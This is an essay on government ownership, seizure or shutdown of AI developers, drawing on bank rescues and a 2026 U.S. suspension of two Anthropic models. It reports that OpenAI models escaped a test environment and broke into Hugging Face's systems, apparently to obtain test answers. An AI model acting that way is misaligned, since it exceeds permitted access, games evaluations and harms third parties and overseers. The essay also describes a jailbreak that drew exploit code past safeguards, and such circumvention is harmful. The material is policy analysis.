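Delaying a sale may also hurt the wider economy. Igan and colleagues found that private investment and credit grew more slowly in countries where governments still held much of what they had bought. They do not claim that state ownership caused this, and a weak economy could easily explain both the slow growth and the unsold shares. They also cite earlier research that found state-owned banks tend to be less profitable and take more credit risk, which would make a long delay partly self-defeating.

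### Does state power ever fully recede?

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, offered a more general explanation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the U.S. government took on new powers in each major war and depression of the twentieth century and gave up only some of them afterward. State power therefore ratcheted upward, with each crisis starting from a higher level than the last.

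Higgs gave several reasons why governments keep some of the power they gain in a crisis. New agencies and the people they serve defend what they have gained. Court rulings that allowed emergency measures remain as precedents. The public also gets used to a larger role for government. He also thought governments in a crisis prefer giving orders to raising taxes, because citizens notice the cost of orders less.

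Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fit this account closely. The Treasury's emergency power to buy their shares expired at the end of 2009, but the funding agreements it signed under that power are still in force. Most of the cost stayed off the government's balance sheet. By 2026 a president could use the two firms to push down mortgage rates, which nobody had proposed as a reason for taking them over.

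Governments eventually sold most of their bank shares. They have fully exited at least 15 of S&P's 29 banks and reduced their holdings in many of the others. The state's share of banking in rich countries rose from about 6 percent in 2008 to a peak of 9 percent in 2014, still well below the 15 percent of 1995. A ratchet in bank ownership would have left that share higher after each crisis, but the long-term trend over this period was downward.

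Higgs's thesis holds up better for the government's authority than for what it owned, and authority interested him more. Britain's 2008 Act gave ministers one year to use its main takeover powers, and the Banking Act 2009 then made such powers permanent. Belgium and the Netherlands passed similar laws after Fortis. None of these countries went back to making officials negotiate with a failing bank's shareholders or improvise a law over a weekend.

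Officials have gained powers over failing banks since 2008 that are meant to make state ownership less likely. European rules now impose losses on a failing bank's creditors before taxpayers. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had ruled out a bailout like the one they gave UBS in 2008, and were ready to use the newer powers if UBS did not buy the bank.

The thesis is a weaker guide to how long a particular takeover will last. It predicts that some state involvement will remain after every crisis, and some nearly always does, even if it is only a stake of a few percent in BNP Paribas. It does not explain why Belgium gave up control of its part of Fortis in seven months while the Netherlands kept a majority of its part for almost fifteen years.

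## Owning, directing or switching off an AI developer: proposals and first uses of state power

In 2026 several American politicians and writers proposed state ownership of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. That June, a U.S. government export-control order led one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks. The order did not give the government shares in the company or any say over who ran it.

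### What a state could take or stop

An AI developer's most unusual asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Customers normally don't receive the weights; they send requests over the internet to the developer's servers and get back answers. A government can therefore cut off customers' access while leaving the weights where they are. But anyone else who has a copy can keep running the model after the developer is stopped.

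| What the state takes or stops | What it gains | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Part of the profits, and votes | Daily control |
| Management | Command over what the company trains and sells | Researchers, who can resign |
| Model weights | The ability to run the model | The skill to train the next one |
| Computing capacity | A limit on training and use | Control of copies that run elsewhere |
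| Public access to a model | An end to customers' use | An end to the company's own use |
| Further training | No stronger model from this company | Any effect on models it has already released |

A government may want shares in an AI developer only for the revenue. Seizure goes further, because the state takes ownership or command of the company, though its models can keep running. A conservatorship would be a form of seizure because it gives the state command without ownership. In switching off, the state orders a company to withdraw a model from use or stop training it. The company keeps its owners, its managers and any models the order does not cover.

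### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told all federal agencies in February to stop using the models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using the models in government work.

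On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused.

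At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not. Allies got no exception, and Trump turned down the British prime minister's request for one.

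Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers lost Anthropic's best models but could move their work to its older ones, the most capable of which was Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to look for every internal tool that might still be sending requests to the suspended models.

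### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Sacks argued that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that the order, unlike license applications, had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

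Lutnick's letter instead cited a rule about goods that foreign military intelligence might use, and did not mention jailbreaks or cybersecurity. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler referred to, so outsiders have had to judge the danger mostly from Anthropic's account.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also warned that if recalling a model over a flaw of this size became the general rule, no developer could release new models, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

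Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order removed a capability that attackers could already have got from a cheaper model.

The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Its first statement had also left out the exploit code. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

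Fable ran on the same model as Mythos, which gave the government a better argument than the one jailbreak did. Anthropic had described Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a small hole in Fable's safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

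But that argument would apply to any model of similar strength, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable ones. The defense secretary publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The earlier quarrel may have affected how the government treated the company.

### The terms of return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of American organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable was available again to customers worldwide the next day.

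Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become worse at routine programming and refused to answer basic biology questions.

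Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for joint research.

Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for this and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

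On June 2, ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models and let developers choose whether to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Yet when Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Companies also have little reason to treat the voluntary route as voluntary after Kessler told Congress they now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow it.

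### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce's letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was new.

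The law applies most clearly to model weights. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some who were needed to fix the safeguards.

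Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a customer's question counts as an export. The export rules require a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access could leak the technology gradually through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But skilled engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and Commerce's rules still do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a release of the source code.

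Rozenshtein is more willing to see a legal basis. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were so weak that only a complete ban would suffice. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

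Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic resolved its own dispute by negotiation.

### Proposals to own a share

The largest ownership proposal came from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In June 2026 he released the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill to take half of every large AI company through a tax paid in newly issued shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including data center, chip and advanced robotics companies as well as developers of large models.

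A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government for free, halving each existing owner's stake. If it later issued 20 shares to employees or investors, it would owe the government 20 more. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a half stake would have been worth about $480 billion.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders, describes a fund from which Congress could spend 5 percent of the value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care. At the fund's expected size, that would be about $350 billion a year before costs.

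The bill is also meant to give the public some control. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would hold exactly half the votes, not a majority, but it would usually win because the other owners would rarely all vote together.

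Two clauses limit what the commission could do in an emergency. The fund may not spend money to save an AI company from failing, as governments did with most of the banks they came to own. The commission also may not use its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This is ordinary competition policy, but it could stop the commission from making several developers pause training at once.

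Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the plan violates the Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The bill calls the transfer a tax, and Congress has broad power to tax, so a court would have to decide whether the transfer is actually a tax. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

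Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested something much smaller. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relays a Financial Times report that under his proposal the leading AI companies would each give 5 percent of their shares to a public fund. Anthropic's contribution would be worth about $48 billion at its May valuation. A 5 percent holding would bring in money but hardly any control. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks separately which forms of ownership share out AI's profits and which improve public oversight.

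Trump hinted in June that he liked the idea of public stakes, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). His administration had already acquired stakes or "golden shares" in about a dozen companies. A golden share can give its holder veto power far out of proportion to its financial value. The government used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

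Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, relays the worry that the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel would lead officials who set chip policy to think as shareholders too. An official regulating an AI developer partly owned by the state would have the same conflict of interest, because a safety order could lower the value of the state's shares.

### Proposals to take a whole company

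Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the leading AI developers if investors give up on them. They think these companies may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and go out of date within months. Under their proposal, public research laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

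Of these proposals, this one most resembles the bank rescues, because the state would step in to keep a failed company's service running. But Schneier and Sanders also argue that the best models are nearly interchangeable and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If so, most customers could switch, and one developer's failure might do less damage than a bank's. Their argument is stronger if several developers fail together, or if the researchers are worth keeping as a team, though civil-service pay would make that hard.

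The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take AI companies because they are dangerous, whether or not they are failing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. After some readers took this as a call for a bailout, he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees the question as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

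Somin's constitutional objection would be stronger if the government took the whole company without payment. Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing because the law excluded any value that depended on state support. Anthropic's investors could point to a valuation of $965 billion that did not depend on a public rescue. Compensating them at that valuation would cost about five times what the Treasury put into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

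### The case against ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes all these plans, including those for small government stakes. He argues that officials who own part of an industry end up choosing its winners, and that companies then compete for political favor. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

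Thierer also worries about speech, because people increasingly get information from AI models, and a government with a stake in the companies could press them to change the models' answers. He thinks the United States' lead over other countries would shrink too, because it came from private companies that were free to experiment. He would rather deal with the risks of AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

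The airline example is good evidence about prices and competition, but it is less relevant to Ackerman's concern, since an airline that charges too much does not endanger people who never fly with it. The June order also weakens the idea that private ownership keeps the government from intervening in companies, because officials with no shares in Anthropic got a commercial model withdrawn and changed. The general rules Thierer prefers would have protected against that better than private ownership did.

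### Control without ownership

Some writers use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in state control over companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will take this approach. The government would first require reports and tests, then restrict certain releases and decide who may use the strongest models. Later it would bring developers into classified projects and direct some of their computing power. It would consider taking ownership only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

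The Cairo Review's essay lists four developments that could speed up state control of AI developers: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a breakthrough by China. A direct takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. The government can avoid those questions by steering a private company that depends on its contracts and permits.

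Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, after a government request. Anthropic made its commitments to get an order lifted, and Congress did not vote on any of them. "Nationalization" may still be the wrong word, since drug companies also need official approval to sell a new medicine and hardly anyone would call them nationalized.

According to the same essay, China's government has less need to own its developers because it can already steer them through registration rules, procurement and access to computing power. It also has a reason to avoid direct control, which might cause a developer to lose its best researchers and fall behind.

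### Blocking a release and stopping training

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power in June, but accepted that the government should have some power of this kind. Days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for authority to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. Blocking a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it afterward, because no customers rely on it yet.

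A later draft bill from Anthropic would, by Ackerman's account, let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50, which seems unfair because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms legal. But the threshold does leave a wide range of serious accidents to courts and other regulators.

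According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which California passed the next year, is much milder. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws up to June 2026, finds that in other states too, the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed mostly required what companies were already doing.

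A few bills in Congress mention nationalization. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review's essay treats this draft as an early sign of contingency planning. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department draw up options that include nationalization, which falls well short of authorizing a takeover.

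### What the government can do under existing law

The table gives the position of the U.S. federal government.

| Action | Existing power | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying a company's models | Its choice as a customer | Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label |
| Test a model before release | Voluntary, under the order of June 2, 2026 | A law to make it compulsory |
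| Keep weights from foreign nationals | Export law | Little, although Commerce dropped its general rule on weights in 2025 |
| Keep foreign nationals from using a model online | Export law, as Commerce read it in June 2026 | Whether use is an export |
| Keep Americans from using a model | Not export law, except as a side effect | A new law |
| Stop a training run by American staff | Not export law | A new law |
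| Buy shares | Agreement with the company | Money and a price |
| Take shares or the whole company by force | No general power | A new law, and compensation |

Other existing laws would not easily fill the gaps. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred the president from using it to block "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Another emergency order on technology was written to keep out foreign products, so it is poorly suited to restricting exports of American ones.

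The Defense Production Act is also weaker than Ackerman suggests. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. But Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

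The conservatorship laws for banks and for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not cover AI developers. If a developer went bankrupt, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, the government could bid for its weights and computers like any other buyer, provided Congress supplied the money. The government would need a new law to take over a solvent developer without its owners' consent, much as Britain needed one before it could nationalize Northern Rock.

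## Would a government seize a dangerous AI developer rather than switch it off?

No government has yet had to decide what to do with an AI developer that was both dangerous and hard to do without. The bank takeovers suggest one answer:

1. When closing a firm would do immediate and visible harm, governments keep its service running.
2. Taking control of the firm lets them do this while appearing to act.
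3. Once in control, they gain reasons to continue.
4. A change of owner does not by itself remove the danger.

So a government would probably seize a dangerous developer that many others depended on, and keep its models running with the danger still there.

A developer is "dangerous" here if its models are likely to cause serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the models act in ways their operators did not intend. It is indispensable, and therefore a systemic firm, if its customers could not replace its models fast enough to avoid serious damage. The argument predicts what a government would do, so people who accept it can still think the government would be wrong.

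### What the bank cases cannot show

Northern Rock, RBS, Fortis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are poor evidence for how often governments keep a failing firm's service running, because they are famous for being kept going. If 100 firms fail and governments rescue 10, someone who studies only those 10 will find that the state kept the service running every time. They would find the same if governments had rescued 50 firms, or one. American regulators have hardly ever resolved a bank in conservatorship.

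A fairer sample would start with every firm whose closure looked likely to do wide damage, including those that governments let fail, such as Lehman Brothers. American officials allowed Lehman to go bankrupt about a week after they took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In a way Lehman supports the argument, since governments spent the following weeks rescuing one bank after another, apparently because its collapse had shown them how much damage a closure could do.

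A dangerous AI developer can do harm whether it closes or stays open, so officials would have to weigh one danger against the other. They never had to do this with failing banks in 2008, because a failing bank does most of its damage by closing, and keeping it open costs money but endangers few people.

Suppose that switching off a model would cost its users $5 billion a month, and that running it carries a 1 percent chance each month of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of running it is $10 billion a month, so switching it off is cheaper. But a government that switches it off will face complaints from users losing $5 billion a month, and will probably never be able to show that it prevented an accident. The argument assumes that governments will give more weight to the visible cost. That is plausible for elected officials, but the bank cases did not test it.

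Nuclear power is a closer comparison. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan took its reactors offline one by one, although they had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity, and paid heavily for imported fuel to replace them. In 2012 the state also took majority voting control of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The company kept supplying electricity, but none of its reactors ran again for more than a decade.

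Japan had just suffered the Fukushima accident, so the danger was already clear, and it could buy gas to replace the lost nuclear power. Still, the case shows that a government can seize a firm, keep its service going and switch off the dangerous part, provided the service can run without that part.

### The summer of 2026

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's two newest models counts against the argument that a government would seize a dangerous AI developer rather than switch it off. The U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw the models but did not take control of anything. It did this even though the suspension caused visible harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that businesses and governments in allied countries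 lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts.

It was an easy test, however, because the models were three days old, so few customers could have depended on them yet, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Officials may not have intended even that much disruption, since the order itself covered only foreign nationals.

A more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) calls this qualitatively different from the jailbreak in June. Yet the Washington response it describes is a letter from senators asking the administration to explain its standards, not an order to withdraw a model.

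So the degree of danger does not seem to have determined the government's response. The available law may have mattered more. Export rules let officials quickly restrict foreigners' access to a product, but they were poorly suited to an accident inside an American company, where one of the two models was not on sale.

The harm from a closure also depends on how good the substitutes are. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer planned to publish. On a 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for an ordinary customer.

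Most customers could probably tolerate a gap of that size, but a security team trying to find flaws before attackers do might not be able to. As substitutes improve, closing one developer will do less harm but also less good, because any danger that comes from a model's capabilities will remain in every other model that has them.

### Could a government run what it had seized?

A bank can lose many of its staff and still collect on its loans. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, writes that an AI developer depends more on particular people. A small number of researchers make the difference between a leading company and an average one, and much of what they know is not written down. They can join a rival whenever they like because California has no non-compete agreements, and many are rich enough to leave on principle.

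The essay describes a scenario in which the Pentagon forces Anthropic to cooperate. The government first wins access to a current model, which falls behind its competitors within a quarter. It then compels the company to train the model to stop refusing requests. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four senior people leave, and investors worry about the next demand. When the company can no longer pay its computing bills, the government guarantees them in return for board seats, gaining control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

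jhallard invented the details in order to trace the mechanism, and one part of it already looks doubtful. The essay expects public conflict with the government to frighten investors away. Anthropic had such a conflict in February and March 2026, and in May investors valued it at $965 billion. But the government never actually compelled the company to do anything in that dispute, so the prediction about staff remains untested.

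Even if researchers quit after a seizure, their loss would mainly affect the next model. To keep the present one running, a government needs the weights, the computers and an operations team. It could probably hold those together for months, which would let hospitals or banks that relied on the model keep working.

The departures could make the seized company less safe, though. jhallard expects alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to leave first. The state could then have the model without the people best able to notice what was wrong with it.

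The staff's bargaining power may also shrink, because developers are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. In jhallard's example, a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives overseeing automated research looks much like a defense contractor. A government that waited might find seizure much easier.

A government may not need to take control of an AI developer to appear to act, because banning a model also looks like action. Governments didn't have that option with large banks in 2008, when closing one would have looked like a failure to act.

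The February dispute is the closest any government has come to making this choice. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on exactly what the government demanded. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favor of banning Anthropic government-wide and formally labeling it a supply chain risk.

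The Center for American Progress objected that the two threats conflicted, since one treated the technology as too risky to buy and the other as too essential to do without. When officials had to choose, they excluded the company, which they could do because other developers were available. Taking control of a developer becomes the better way to appear decisive only when a ban would do obvious damage.

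### Reasons to continue

A government that owns a company can stop a dangerous activity on the first day and still take ten years to dispose of the company. Britain held shares in RBS for sixteen and a half years, but a slow sale doesn't show that a government would refuse to close a company it owns. NRAM, the part of Northern Rock that Britain wound down, made no new loans in the eleven years before its final sale. Ireland liquidated the state-owned Anglo Irish Bank overnight.

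The British and American governments were closing businesses whose services few people still needed, and they found this harder while demand remained. Britain stopped shrinking Northern Rock when mortgage lending collapsed, and President Trump reversed the long reduction in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own mortgage holdings to lower mortgage rates.

In each case the government abandoned a plan to reduce risk because the firm had become useful for something else. These reversals, more than the length of time a government held any firm, suggest that control creates reasons to continue.

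The tendency may not require ownership. In a 1971 book on regulated utilities, quoted by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Alfred Kahn thought a regulator responsible for keeping a service going would come to identify the public's interest with that of the companies providing it. Kahn was describing private companies, so a government that only gave orders to an AI developer could develop the same tendency.

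Governments also have their own uses for AI models. Reports in June 2026 suggested that the U.S. National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to an essay in The Cairo Review, which adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The essay predicts that if the armed forces come to depend on frontier models, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the developer. An order to switch off such a model would then deprive the government of a tool its armed forces rely on.

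The US government also has money at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government has become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. A long halt in AI development would probably reduce demand for chips and lower the value of those shares.

The February dispute suggests that a government that seized an AI developer might loosen the limits on its models. When the Pentagon threatened to take control of Anthropic's product, it wanted fewer limits on how it could use the models, whereas a safety agency might have asked for more. Why the government seizes a developer, and which department does it, could matter as much as whether it does so at all.

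### What public money cannot fix

A government can fix a financial firm's insolvency by covering the shortfall, as the Treasury did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Giving money to an AI developer does not change how its models behave. A model with a 1 percent chance each month of causing a disaster would still have that chance after the Treasury put $50 billion into the developer.

Prolonged state control then becomes a safety problem as well as a financial one. If the risk of a disaster is a constant 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one over a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. Over ten years it is about 70 percent.

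| Monthly risk | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent | 70 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 3 percent | 6 percent | 45 percent |

If a model's yearly risk stayed constant, a state owner that cut that risk in half but ran the model for ten years would leave the public in much more danger than a private owner that ran it for one. That assumption is crude, because people might learn the model's faults and guard against them, or attackers might find new uses for it.

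Whether a new owner could reduce the risk depends on what causes it, and commentators on the Hugging Face break-in disagree about the cause. Spencer Fane stresses that nobody told the models to attack another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people in charge, who had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in an environment that was not properly isolated. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right, a more careful owner could have prevented the break-in without changing the models.

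Changing an AI developer's owner would help less if nobody knows how to remove the danger it poses. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Nationalizing the company would reduce that risk only if the state then ran it very differently or stopped its work.

### The case that seizure makes stopping easier

The best reply to the argument is that a government might have to own a developer in order to stop it. Private developers have strong reasons to keep training new models. jhallard writes that they have signed contracts for computing power worth tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that new models will keep attracting investment. A company that paused training for a year might be unable to pay. The state could cover the bills while the machines stood idle, much as the British government held Northern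 Rock's mortgages until it could sell them at a decent price.

Public ownership would also remove the pressure to impress investors. Schneier and Sanders argue that rival companies now train ever larger models partly to keep investors excited about their shares. A public laboratory could decide how much training was worth its cost. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it might be better if the most advanced AI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

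Owning a developer would also let a government see what happens inside it. In July the danger arose during OpenAI's own testing, and withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped it. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies use and contain their models. Officials who ran a developer could inspect its experiments, end one that worried them and restrict access to the model weights, without first having to prove their case in court against a hostile company.

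Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if the United States brought its AI developers into one national project, a later slowdown might be simpler because fewer organizations would have to agree to it. The project could also turn to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

Barnett and Scher nevertheless oppose such a project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They compare a halt with three other paths: a national project that races for dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. The table shows their ratings.

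| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, moving AI development from private companies to the state greatly reduces misuse, because fewer people can access the models. It does not reduce the risk that humans lose control of them, and it makes war more likely because other countries would see it as a weapons program.

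The ratings are the judgments of two people who had already chosen a side, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares a successful halt with a national project that is racing. A government that seized a developer to slow it down would fit neither description. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out. A short one might work within the United States, where most frontier development happens, but a long one would need worldwide enforcement.

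Barnett and Scher's more useful warning is that the people running a national project might have to give up their own power to stop it. They leave open who would make that decision and what would persuade those people.

Owning a developer probably makes it easier for a government to stop it, but also makes the government less likely to want to.

### Three developers

The argument hardly applies to a developer whose models are safe but which has run out of money, because there is no danger for a new owner to leave in place. A rival would probably buy the business out of bankruptcy, as JPMorgan Chase took over First Republic's deposits. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that a bankrupt AI company's most valuable assets are often its training data and model weights, which are hard to sell and carry legal problems.

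If no buyer appeared, the government could reasonably pay to keep the service going. Schneier and Sanders call the companies "too valuable to let die" in this situation. The worst outcome would be a waste of public money. The government would also have to decide quickly what it wanted, because a model starts to lose its value within months, whereas a mortgage can earn interest for twenty-five years.

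Next, suppose a developer's model is dangerous, but customers can switch to another within a few days. The argument then fails at its first step, because a government can order the model's withdrawal, as one did in June, and has little reason to take on the company's staff and debts. But it needs to check that the substitutes are safer. If customers move to a foreign model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, the order will not have reduced the danger. The senators raised a similar worry about Chinese models in their letter after the Hugging Face break-in.

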